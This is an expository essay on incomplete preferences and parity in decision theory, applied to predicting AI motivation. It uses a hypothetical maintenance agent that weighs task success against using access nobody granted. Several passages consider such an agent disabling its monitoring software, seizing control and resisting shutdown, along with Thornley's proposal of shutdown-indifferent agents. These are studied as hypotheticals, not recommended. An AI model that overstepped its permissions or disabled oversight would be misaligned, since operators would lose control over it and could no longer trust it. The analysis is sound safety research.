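# Incomplete Preferences and Parity as Models of Unsettled AI Motivation

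## What it means to lack a preference

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit with its beliefs and goals. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, or a piece of software. A preference is a comparison of two options from the agent's own point of view. The standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or counts them equal. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that real agents are like this, and since the 1960s they have built theories for agents whose preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the agent does neither.

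Those theories are now useful in the study of artificial intelligence. People who worry about what a powerful AI system would do with an option it has never had usually ask what it would prefer, but it may have no preference. Whether that makes sense depends on what "lacking a preference" means, and the phrase can describe at least two quite different conditions.

### The basic relations

Theorists usually start from one relation, weak preference, and build the others out of it. Write x ≿ y for "the agent finds x at least as preferable as y". The standard definitions, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), are then:

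- Strict preference (x ≻ y): x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not.
- Indifference (x ~ y): x ≿ y and y ≿ x both hold.
- Transitivity: if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.
- Completeness: for any x and y, at least one of x ≿ y and y ≿ x holds.

For any two options x and y, we can ask whether an agent finds x at least as preferable as y, and whether it finds y at least as preferable as x. If only the first answer is yes, the agent strictly prefers x, and if only the second is yes, it strictly prefers y. If both are yes, it is indifferent, and if both are no, it has a preferential gap. Completeness is the axiom that preferential gaps never occur.

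The completeness axiom is more reasonable for some options than for others. It looks harmless if the options are all investment portfolios, but much less so if the agent must compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, to use the encyclopedia's example. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness at all, because they think it governs the judgements an agent has without requiring the agent to have one about everything.

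In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries (options that yield various outcomes with known chances) follow expected utility exactly when they satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further axioms. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of a number attached to each outcome. The theorem needs completeness because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so an agent that gives every option a single number must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed that it might be more realistic to admit cases where a person can neither say which option is preferable nor call them equally desirable.

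### The sweetening test

Someone who shrugs when asked to choose between pistachio and mint ice cream may be indifferent or may have a gap in their preferences. Improving one option slightly can show which. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) adds chocolate chips to the mint. If the customer prefers mint with chips to plain mint, but still has no preference between mint with chips and pistachio, then they were not indifferent between pistachio and plain mint. If they had been, transitivity would require them to prefer mint with chips to pistachio. By contrast, if the choice were between two identical cups of mint, adding chips to one would make the customer prefer it.

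No single utility function can represent the customer's preferences, because it would have to give pistachio the same number as both plain mint and mint with chips, while giving mint with chips a higher number than plain mint.

*The shutdown problem*, an earlier post by Thornley, turns the test into two definitions. An agent is indifferent between two options when any improvement (sweetening) or worsening (souring) of either one would produce a preference. It has a gap when some sweetening or souring would still leave it without a preference. Other changes can produce a preference even when there is a gap. Thornley has a gap between pistachio and mint ice cream, for example, but would take the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint.

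The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) finds a hint of this reasoning in Leonard Savage's work from 1954 and a full version in the work of Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa, from 1958. Joseph Raz later applied it to the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang, who calls it the small improvement argument, has used it to argue for a relation between options besides better, worse and equally good.

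Its weak point is its reliance on transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes, among the standard counterexamples to transitivity, a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who likes less sugar, and can taste a difference of ten grains but not of six, will prefer a cup with 0 grains to one with 12 but have no preference between either of those and a cup with 6. This is the ice-cream pattern, even though the drinker cares only about sweetness and just can't taste the smaller differences. So a surviving lack of preference is good evidence of a gap only where the agent can tell the options apart.

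### An agent with two scores

The running example is an AI agent that maintains a company's computers. It scores each course of action on task success, t, and on respect for the permissions it has been given, r, using open-ended scales. Option A = (10, 4) gets the job done but uses access that nobody granted. Option B = (4, 10) keeps closely to the permissions but leaves much of the job undone. A+ = (11, 4) is A with slightly better work.

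The agent values an option at w·t + (1−w)·r, where w is the weight on task success. Engineers combine goals in this way all the time. The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how the planning software of a self-driving car adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody defends the resulting numbers as the ethically correct ones. Suppose, then, that no single w is the right one for the maintenance agent, and that every w from 1/3 to 2/3 counts as acceptable. The agent weakly prefers one option to another only if the first scores at least as high on every acceptable weighting. Wang sketches much the same design, an ensemble of reward models with different weights that must be unanimous, as a way for an AI agent to register that a choice is hard. (Sets of utility functions,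 of which this is a simple case, have a theory of their own.)

Each value changes in a straight line as w changes, so it is enough to check the two ends of the range.

| Option | t | r | Value at w = 1/3 | Value at w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| A+ | 11 | 4 | 6.33 | 8.67 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

At w = 1/3, option B leads A by 8 to 6, and at w = 2/3, A leads B by 8 to 6, so the agent weakly prefers neither to the other. A+, a sweetened version of A, beats A on every acceptable weighting, so the agent strictly prefers it to A. But B still leads A+ by 8 to 6.33 at w = 1/3 and trails it by 6 to 8.67 at w = 2/3. Since A+ and B are also unranked, the agent has a preferential gap between A and B.

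The agent in the example knows all the scores exactly, and more information about A or B would not help it. Wang makes the same point about hard choices in general, but acknowledges that a minority of philosophers think such choices are always hard because of ignorance.

The other three options are A− = (9, 4), a slightly worse version of A; N = (7, 7), a compromise; and M = (2, 13), which is more cautious than B and gets even less done.

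### What counts as a preference in a machine

"Preference" here means a pattern in what a system chooses, or is disposed to choose. It does not imply that the system wants anything or has subjective experience. Behaviour is what matters for predicting what an AI system will do. Thornley adopts a strict version of this definition, on which an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Thornley adds that ordinary human preference may well involve more than behaviour.

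Even if preference is only choice, an agent's preferences can be incomplete. A single choice can't show this, because an agent facing two options must end up with one of them, but several choices together can. Someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chips, but always takes mint with chips over mint, has displayed incomplete preferences in behaviour alone. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok 2018) accounts for both points by giving each agent two relations, one for the rankings the agent is sure of, which may be incomplete, and one for the choices an observer sees, which is always complete. The maintenance agent will do either A or B when the moment comes, and an observer will record a choice, but the agent may still have no ranking of A and B that it is sure of.

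Wang is more sceptical, and holds that choice behaviour alone cannot distinguish this kind of hardness from equality or uncertainty. That is clearly correct against anyone who infers a gap from one fifty-fifty choice. It has less force against the three-pair pattern, which is evidence against equality, though uncertainty could still explain it.

A neural network produces some output for any input, so there is always a fact about what it would do, or with what probability, in an exactly specified situation. But such a disposition reflects a preference only if the outputs are consistent when someone poses the same choice in different words, in a different order, or on another day.

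### Why the question arises for AI

We usually learn an agent's preference by offering it a choice and watching what it picks, but some choices cannot be tested safely this way. An AI system too weak to take over its operators' computers does not really have that option, and testing a system strong enough to do so would be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test on safe inputs, then rely on the results when the system meets dangerous ones, where one failure could be irreversible. Carlsmith adds that safe tests get scarcer as systems become more capable, because more situations contain a dangerous option. Developers cannot test some behavior at all, such as how a system would act if it were much more intelligent than it is.

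In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare testing an AI with a staged choice to making a co-worker mock dictator of a town to find out how he would behave as dictator of the country. The co-worker knows that the townspeople can still beat him up. Likewise, an AI that developers can fool with a fake weapon is a different system from one that has built a real weapon and understands it.

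Carlsmith does not think the lack of a direct test is hopeless by itself, since we can be quite sure that a good friend would not commit murder given the chance, even if the friend has never had it. That is true, but the inference relies on the friend's attitude to murder being settled, and it is about as settled as attitudes get. If an AI system's attitude to seizing control is equally settled, its conduct in smaller matters is evidence about that attitude. If the attitude is unsettled, developers may learn a good deal from the same conduct about smaller matters but very little about whether the system would seize control.

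Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the AI company assesses its own models, leaves room for this worry. It lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Its argument about misalignment includes the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which has to be made again for each more capable model.

Whether a system has a hidden preference or a gap matters in practice. A good enough method, perhaps one that examines the network's internals, could uncover a hidden but definite preference before the system chooses. If there is a gap, even a perfect method would find only the gap, and what the system eventually does may depend on chance, how the choice is presented, or any training it has had in the meantime. A gap can also be desirable. Thornley proposes creating gaps deliberately, by training agents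 to have no preference between any two futures in which they are shut down at different times, however much better one of them is in other respects. Thornley argues that such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

### Candidate descriptions

Suppose a system becomes able, for the first time, to disable the software that monitors it. There are at least seven ways to describe its attitude toward doing so compared with continuing its work.

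- It has a definite preference that nobody has discovered. *Preferences* calls incompleteness of this sort uniquely resolvable: what looks like a missing ranking hides a complete one.
- It is indifferent, and the smallest advantage on either side would decide the matter.
- It has a preferential gap, which small advantages may fail to close. If later events do close it, they might do so in either direction.
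- The options are on a par. This is Chang's proposal, on which two options can be comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.
- It is vague which option the system prefers, in the way that it can be vague whether a man is bald.
- It has no attitude yet, because it has formed no internal description of disabling the monitor for an attitude to be about.
- Its choices are noisy. Random sampling or small changes of wording scatter them, whatever ranking lies underneath.

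Under all seven descriptions, the system has no record of choosing between the options until someone offers it the choice. The descriptions differ in what happens when someone slightly improves one option, repeats the choice or trains the system further, and the following sections use those differences to tell them apart.

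## Utility theory without completeness: Aumann, Bewley and sets of utilities

The maintenance agent has a preferential gap between A and B because the acceptable weightings rank them differently. Economists worked out a general theory of such agents decades before anyone could build one. They started by asking how much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would still hold without the completeness axiom.

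### Aumann's one-way utility function

The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the first systematic answer in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought that all the axioms misdescribe real people, but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for rational people. Some decisions are so hypothetical that a person who will never face them may be unable to give an honest answer. Others are too complex for intuition. People can also have rough preferences without having exact ones. Someone might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if those odds were reversed, but be unwilling to name the break-even point.

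Aumann's point about hypothetical decisions applies to AI systems, except that their decisions may not stay hypothetical. The missing preference does no harm in Aumann's case because the person will never face the decision. But an AI system may well face a choice next year that is only hypothetical while its developers are testing it.

Aumann kept transitivity and versions of the other two axioms, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change how the agent ranks them. If the agent prefers x to y, it also prefers a 40% chance of x (and otherwise z) to a 40% chance of y (and otherwise z). Continuity means, roughly, that no difference in value is infinitely greater than another. Aumann used a weak form, which requires that if the agent prefers every mixture of x and y to z, however small the chance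 of x, then it does not prefer z to y.

Even the weak form excludes lexicographic rankings, in which one consideration always comes first and another only breaks ties, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Suppose the maintenance agent put permissions first. It would prefer A− = (9, 4) to a plan that scores (4, 4), because the two tie on permissions and A− scores higher on the other consideration. But if the plan is mixed with any chance of B = (4, 10), however small, expected respect for permissions rises above 4, and the agent prefers the mixture to A−. So agents with an absolute rule of this kind fall outside the theory, whether or not they have gaps.

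Aumann derived a utility function u from these axioms, at least when there are finitely many basic outcomes. The utility of a lottery is still its expected utility. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), and if it is indifferent, then u(x) = u(y). But the converse fails, because the agent may have no preference between x and y even when u(x) > u(y).

For the maintenance agent, the valuation at w = 1/2 is such a function. It gives A+ and M 7.5 each, A, B and N 7 each, and A− 6.5. These values match every strict preference the agent has among the six options: A+ over A, A over A−, and A+ over A−. They also put A+ above B, although the agent has no preference between those two. A weight of 0.6 would serve equally well but puts A ahead of B by 7.6 to 6.4, and a weight of 0.4 reverses those scores. No single one of these functions shows which of its differences correspond to preferences.

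A single function does not even determine whether an agent has gaps in its preferences. A second agent that always uses w = 1/2 has complete preferences, yet the same function u represents both agents in Aumann's sense. The function is still useful for choosing, because an agent that takes the option with the highest u on a menu never passes over one it strictly prefers to its choice. Any such option would have a higher u.

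Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, reported that Theorem B of the 1962 paper was false as stated and that Theorem C needed a corresponding change. Theorem B holds if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences, or if a stronger continuity axiom replaces the weak one. The maintenance agent meets the first condition, since the valuations at w = 1/3 and w = 2/3 are enough to define all its preferences. Later economists based the whole theory on describing an agent by several functions at once.

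### The multi-utility theorem

The central result comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which appeared in a journal in 2004. It assumes that the possible outcomes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes qualifies, and so do all sums of money between two limits. The axioms concern weak preference over lotteries:

- Reflexivity: p ≿ p for every lottery p.
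- Transitivity, as in the standard theory.
- Independence: p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r, for every lottery r and every α above 0 and up to 1.
- Continuity: if p₁, p₂, … approach p, and q₁, q₂, … approach q, and pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, then p ≿ q.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≿ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

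where E[u(p)] is the expected value of u under p. This is a multi-utility representation. If completeness holds too, one function is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

The implication between preference and utility now holds in both directions, so the set of utility functions U fully determines the agent's preferences. The agent strictly prefers p to q when every function in U rates p at least as high as q and at least one rates it higher. It has no preference when one function rates p higher and another rates q higher. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, suggest thinking of the functions as several "rational selves", each with complete preferences, who must all agree before the agent prefers one option to another.

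A set of utility functions can easily represent the preferences of Aumann's cocoa drinker. If coffee has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, the drinker's two rough preferences require every function in the set to give cocoa a utility between 0.25 and 0.75. The set might contain a function for each value from 0.3 to 0.7. In that case, the drinker doesn't rank cocoa against a lottery with a 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of coffee, and has no break-even point to discover.

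The table gives all six options for the maintenance agent, with a fair coin toss between A and B added at the bottom.

| Option | (t, r) | Value at w = 1/3 | Value at w = 2/3 | Strictly preferred to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (11, 4) | 6.33 | 8.67 | A, A− |
| A | (10, 4) | 6 | 8 | A− |
| A− | (9, 4) | 5.67 | 7.33 | none |
| B | (4, 10) | 8 | 6 | none |
| N | (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | none |
| M | (2, 13) | 9.33 | 5.67 | none |
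| Coin toss between A and B | A or B | 7 | 7 | none |

The agent ranks only three of the fifteen pairs that the six options form, because it regards a change as an improvement only if the change gains at least two points on one scale for every point lost on the other. Going from B to M gains three points of respect for permissions and loses two of task success, a ratio of only 1.5 to one. Going from B to A gains six points of task success and loses six of respect for permissions. The agent would prefer A to B only if A's task success rose to at least 16.

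The same rule shows why the theorem is true. If we plot the possible changes, with the change in t on one axis and the change in r on the other, the improvements fill a wedge with its tip at zero. Each of the wedge's two straight edges corresponds to one utility function. If the agent's preferences are complete, the wedge widens to a half-plane, which has one edge and so gives one function. In the general proof, which McCarthy and colleagues set out for a wide class of cases, independence ensures that whether a change is an improvement does not depend on the starting point. Together, independence and transitivity make the improvements a convex cone, which is the wedge in many dimensions, and continuity makes the cone closed. Any closed convex cone is the intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space gives a utility function.

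With infinitely many outcomes, the exact form of continuity matters. Dubra and colleagues asked whether a weaker form would suffice, and McCarthy and colleagues proved that one natural candidate, which concerns only mixtures of two lotteries at a time, does not. That candidate does suffice when the number of outcomes is finite, so the problem again doesn't affect the maintenance agent.

An agent's preferences determine a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function up to the choice of unit and zero point, but they determine a set of utilities less tightly. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone once all the constant functions are included in each. One can therefore rescale any function in the set, shift it by a constant, or include weighted averages of functions already there without changing any preference. The maintenance agent can be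 described equally well by its two end weightings, by those two plus w = 1/2, or by the whole range between them. Adding w = 0.7 would describe a different agent, which no longer regards two points of respect for permissions as enough to make up for one point of task success.

So one should not take the "selves" too literally, or try to count them. Suppose one engineer requires agreement between two reward models, and another requires it among those two and 198 more whose weights lie between theirs. Their agents have identical preferences. At most, an agent's choices could reveal the outer edges of its set of utilities.

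### The compromise and the coin toss

Independence has a consequence that many people find odd. At any weight w, the coin toss between A and B is worth

½[10w + 4(1−w)] + ½[4w + 10(1−w)] = 7.

The compromise N = (7, 7) is also worth 7 at every w, so the agent is exactly indifferent between N and the toss, although it has a gap between N and A and another between N and B. If the compromise is slightly worse, say (6.9, 6.9), the agent strictly prefers the toss to it. But the agent prefers neither A nor B to this worse compromise, because A is worth only 6 at w = 1/3 and B is worth only 6 at w = 2/3.

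Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, thinks this is a real problem. Lederman's example is a consumer who has no preference for or against trading two oranges for four apples, or trading two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between the two trades yields one extra apple and one extra orange on average, so a multi-utility consumer may well prefer the toss to not trading. But the consumer will end up with only one of the trades, and prefers neither to not trading. Lederman therefore proposes Negative Dominance, the axiom that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. For complete preferences, this amounts to a principle that everybody accepts. When preferences have gaps in both directions, as in the example, the axiom conflicts with independence. Lederman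 constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

A defender of the multi-utility theory can reply that the agent has no grounds to object to the toss, because it beats the worse compromise on every acceptable weighting. The defender can add that (6.9, 6.9) would never be the best option on any acceptable weighting if A and B were also available, since one of those two is always worth at least 7. This is a good reply if one of the weightings is right and the agent just doesn't know which. It is weaker if no weighting is right, because then the toss being better on each of them, for opposite reasons, is not obviously a reason to toss. In the maintenance case, the agent would rather let a coin decide whether it uses access nobody granted than accept a compromise a tenth of a point worse on both scales. Many engineers would not want that. To avoid it,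 they would have to drop the unanimity rule for lotteries, or drop independence as well.

### Bewley's model: many probabilities

The maintenance agent knows every score, but an agent can also have a gap in its preferences because it does not know how likely outcomes are. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Truman Bewley, another economist, formalized the distinction by dropping completeness. His *Knightian Decision Theory*, written in 1986 and published in 2002, describes an agent with one utility function and a set of probability distributions.

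Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, give the formal statement. Let f and g be acts, meaning options whose outcomes depend on which state of the world turns out to be the real one. Let u be the agent's utility function and P its set of probability distributions. Then

f ≿ g if and only if Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every p in P.

Suppose an agent can pay 5 for a bet that yields a prize if some event occurs and nothing otherwise. The agent thinks the event's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.6 but cannot narrow the range. Let utility equal money for small sums.

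| Prize | Expected gain if p = 0.3 | Expected gain if p = 0.6 | Attitude to betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | +1 | no preference |
| 12 | −1.4 | +2.2 | no preference |
| 17 | +0.1 | +5.2 | prefers to bet |

Raising the prize from 10 to 12 sweetens the bet without producing a preference, so the lack of preference is a gap and not indifference. The gap covers prizes from about 8.33, where betting breaks even at the highest probability, to about 16.67, where it breaks even at the lowest. An agent that put the probability at exactly 0.45 would be indifferent only at a prize of about 11.11 and would have a preference at every other prize.

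In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) propose a way to measure such a gap. The agent is offered a choice between the bet and a lottery with the same two payoffs and a known chance of winning. It will have no preference between them when that chance is between 0.3 and 0.6, so its beliefs about the event are incomplete to the extent of 0.3. Karni and Vierø prove that in models like Bewley's this measure does not depend on the size of the payoffs.

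Under Bewley's rule, an agent weakly prefers f to g if every probability in the set supports f. Nakamura and Yanagita compare this with a rule that Lehrer and Teper studied, which requires only that at least one probability support f. An agent following the second rule has complete but intransitive preferences. For example, it is indifferent between not betting and betting for a prize of 10, and between not betting and betting for a prize of 12, but it prefers the bet for 12 to the bet for 10.

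So the same set of probabilities can produce either an agent with gaps or an agent with intransitive indifference, and both show the ice-cream pattern. The sweetening test classifies this pattern as a gap only because the test assumes transitivity. For predicting the agent, the label probably matters less than the width of the range, which is the same on both descriptions.

### Inertia

Unanimity does not determine what the agent does when its probabilities rank the options differently. To settle these cases, Bewley added a separate assumption, inertia, under which one option is the status quo and the agent leaves it only for an alternative it prefers. The bet with a prize of 10 has an expected payoff of 3 at one end of the probability range and 6 at the other. With inertia, an agent that does not own the bet will pay at most 3 for it, and an agent that owns it will not sell it for less than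 6. At a price of 5, neither trades. Two agents with the same beliefs and utilities can therefore hold opposite positions indefinitely, just because they started with them.

None of the axioms implies inertia. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences could toss a coin or always take the new option. The central problem in *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version of the paper, is to make inertia precise and defend it as rational.

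It is realistic. In a series of experiments, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often. They found the same bias in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes. But they call it a bias, and they draw possible explanations from economics, psychology and decision theory. Their findings don't show that people should behave this way, or that they do so because of gaps in their preferences.

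The trouble of switching doesn't justify inertia, at least when the trouble is small. A little trouble in switching is equivalent to a small sweetening of the status quo, and when there is a gap between two options, slightly sweetening one need not make the agent prefer it. If switching is so much trouble that the agent prefers to stay, it has a reason to stay, but there is no longer a gap to which inertia could apply.

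A better argument is that the status quo may carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, consider an employee who does not know which pension contribution is best. If well-meaning administrators generally make the most common choice the default, the employee may do well to keep it, and taking the default into account might be more rational than ignoring it. However, the argument depends on how the default was set, and Gilboa and Wang acknowledge that copying others can lead whole groups into bad decisions. The argument also bases inertia on the agent's beliefs, so it does not justify inertia for an agent with no reason to trust the default.

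Inertia also prevents an agent from trading its way to a worse option. An agent that swaps freely across gaps in its preferences might exchange A+ for B and then B for A, which is worse than A+. Other rules could prevent this too.

Inertia looks like a sensible policy for some agents in some surroundings, but not like a requirement of rationality. Its effect also depends on what the agent takes the status quo to be. Suppose the maintenance agent becomes able to disable its monitoring software, and its weightings rank the options differently. If it takes the running monitor as the status quo, inertia keeps the monitor on. If it takes its current plan as the status quo, and that plan already includes disabling the monitor, inertia favours going ahead, and the agent will stop at an operator's request only if stopping is better on every weighting. Developers who hope that an undecided system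 will leave things alone need to know which status quo it uses.

Wide gaps in a system's preferences make it harder to predict. In a simple model of investment, Karni and Vierø show that an investor with more incomplete preferences reacts less to price changes, but that a wider range of portfolios is consistent with those preferences. Someone who knows the investor's preferences is therefore less able to predict which portfolio the investor will start with, but more able to predict that the investor will keep it.

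### Beliefs and tastes

The maintenance agent's table can also describe one of Bewley's agents. Let t be what an option pays if some event occurs, r what it pays if the event does not occur, and w the event's probability. Then A is a bet that pays 10 if the event occurs and 4 if it does not, B is the reverse bet, and N pays 7 either way. The numbers and gaps in the table stay the same, but what could close the gaps is different.

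Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. They represent indecisive tastes with one probability distribution and many utility functions. Bewley's model covers indecisive beliefs, using one utility function and many probability distributions. Karni and Vierø give a medical example that involves at least indecisive tastes. One treatment is expected to add twenty years of life at 70% quality, and another fifteen years at 90%. A patient could fully accept both forecasts and still have no preference between the treatments.

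Information can resolve indecision that comes from imprecise beliefs. If the bettor learns that the event's probability is 0.55, the bet with a prize of 10 is worth 5.5, and the bettor will pay 5 for it. If the probability turns out to be 0.35, the bettor will decline. Partial information may not be enough, since narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves the bet worth anything from 4 to 6. *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations* (2014) develops a theory of agents whose gaps are all of this kind. It assumes that an agent could decide between any two options given enough information, though the information may have to be extremely precise. The maintenance agent does not satisfy that assumption, because it already knows all the scores and still can't decide.

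The design does not always make it obvious whether a gap is one of belief or taste. If the maintenance agent's weights represent its doubts about what the company's managers want, then some weight is correct, the agent could find out more by asking, and the gap is one of belief. But if the managers have not settled the matter, there may be no correct weight. Some philosophers would then say that it is vague which weight is correct. Asking might still prompt the managers to decide, and a choice by the agent might narrow the range of weights it uses afterwards, but the managers or the agent would then be settling the question, not discovering an existing answer.

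A preference gap can come from unsettled probabilities and unsettled utilities at once, so Karni and Vierø's general model requires agreement across every combination of an acceptable probability and an acceptable utility function. Suppose the maintenance agent could try a new repair, again using access nobody granted, that scores (16, 4) if it works and (4, 4) if it fails. The agent puts the chance of success between 0.3 and 0.6, and the alternative is B, worth 8 at w = 1/3 and 6 at w = 2/3. Suppose tests then reveal the exact chance. At 0.3, the repair is worth 5.2 and 6.4 at the two weights, and at 0.6 it is worth 6.4 and 8.8. Throughout this range, B wins at the first weight and the repair at the second. The tests would settle the choice only if the chance fell far enough outside the range the agent expected. The agent would prefer B at a chance of 0.25 or lower, and the repair only if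 success were certain. An AI system could thus learn the exact chance that an unfamiliar option would succeed and still have no preference about taking it.

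## Telling indecision from indifference by observing choices

Anyone who knows the maintenance agent's acceptable weightings can work out where the gaps in its preferences are. An outside observer sees only what the agent does, and economists have often concluded that preferences inferred from choices must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006) set out to refute this in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) gives the usual defence of completeness: "people, in the end, make choices".

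Recording one pick from each pair of options is not enough to show that an agent is undecided. Suppose the maintenance agent chooses the cautious option whenever it has a gap in its preferences. It takes B over A, B over A+, and A+ over A. An observer who records these picks will conclude that it ranks B first, A+ second and A third, and repeating the observations will confirm this. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, makes the general point that whatever an undecided person selects from a pair, a person with complete preferences could have selected too.

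Savage avoided the problem by using the relation "is not preferred to", which is automatically complete because two options can't each be preferred to the other. But this relation doesn't distinguish indifference from preference gaps and, like the rule that Lehrer and Teper studied, it need not be transitive when the agent has gaps.

### Sets of acceptable choices

Eliaz and Ok's approach requires knowing every option the agent would be willing to choose from each menu, not just the one it picks. A choice correspondence, C, assigns to each menu S the set C(S) of these options. If a guest would happily take either tea or coffee, then C({tea, coffee}) = {tea, coffee}, whichever they take.

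Suppose the maintenance agent accepts any option unless it strictly prefers something else on the menu. The table compares it with a second agent, which also prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between A and B.

| Menu | Accepted by the maintenance agent | Accepted by the indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A, B | A, B |
| {A, A+} | A+ | A+ |
| {A+, B} | A+, B | A+ |
| {A, A+, B} | A+, B | A+ |

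The standard test of such data is the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. Suppose a menu S contains options x and y, and the agent accepts y from S. If the agent also accepts x from at least one menu that contains y, WARP requires it to accept x from S too. Accepting x when y is available is taken to show that x is at least as good as y, so if y is good enough to accept from S, x is too. On a finite set of options, an agent satisfies WARP exactly when some complete and transitive ranking explains its choices.

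The indifferent agent satisfies WARP, but the maintenance agent violates it. The maintenance agent accepts A from {A, B} and accepts B from {A, A+, B}, so WARP requires it to accept A from the larger menu too. It rejects A there because A+ is available and better.

### The weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority

Eliaz and Ok weaken WARP by changing one word. Their axiom, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority (WARNI), requires the agent to accept x from S only if x has held its own against every option the agent accepts from S, where WARP asks for just one:

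- WARP: x ∈ C(S) if, for some y in C(S), there is a menu T containing y with x ∈ C(T).
- WARNI: x ∈ C(S) if, for every y in C(S), there is a menu T containing y with x ∈ C(T).

The maintenance agent accepts A+ and B from {A, A+, B}. It has accepted A when B was available, but it never accepts A when A+ is available, so refusing A is consistent with WARNI. The same is true when it refuses A from {A, A+}. These are the only refusals in the table, so the agent satisfies WARNI.

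For a finite set of options, Eliaz and Ok's theorem states that a choice correspondence satisfies WARNI exactly when there is a reflexive and transitive relation ≿, possibly incomplete, such that

C(S) = {x in S : there is no y in S with y ≻ x}.

So the agent accepts every option that no other option on the menu beats. Lombardi's *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?* connects the axiom to a similar condition, in which no accepted option is worse than another on the menu and every refused option is worse than at least one accepted option.

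Transitivity follows from WARNI. Say that x beats y if the agent accepts only x from {x, y}, and suppose that x beats y and y beats z. If the agent accepted y from {x, y, z}, where x is also available, WARNI would require it to accept y from {x, y}, which it doesn't. Likewise, if it accepted z from {x, y, z}, WARNI would require it to accept z from {y, z}, which it doesn't. So the agent accepts only x from {x, y, z}. If it accepted z from {x, z}, WARNI would require it to accept z from {x, y, z} as well, since x is the only option it accepts there. It doesn't, so x beats z.

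Violating WARNI doesn't prove that an agent has no gaps in its preferences, because it may have gaps and choose differently when it meets them. The maintenance agent doesn't rank the slightly worse compromise N− (6.9, 6.9) against A or B, so it accepts N− from a menu with either one. By WARNI, it must then also accept N− when A and B are both available. Some designers would prefer a rule on which the agent accepts an option only if it is best on at least one acceptable weighting. When A and B are both available, N− isn't best on any of them, so an agent following that rule would refuse it and violate WARNI.

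Eliaz and Ok suggest that their theory may also explain preference reversals. In the classic experiments, people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. This is inconsistent if preferences are complete. Someone with a gap between the two bets could do both without going against any of their preferences.

### When do two unranked options count as equal?

The formula for C(S) uses only strict preference, so it doesn't separate indifference from a gap. Eliaz and Ok separate them by looking at third options. In the version in Ok and Tserenjigmid's *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (2022), an agent that prefers neither x nor y to the other is indifferent between them if, for every other option z, it prefers x to z exactly when it prefers y to z, and z to x exactly when it prefers z to y. If this fails for some z, the agent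 is undecided between x and y.

The maintenance agent prefers A+ to A but not to B, so it is undecided between A and B. It is also undecided between A+ and B, because it prefers A+ to A but does not prefer B to A. The sweetening test is the special case in which the third option is an improved version of one of the first two.

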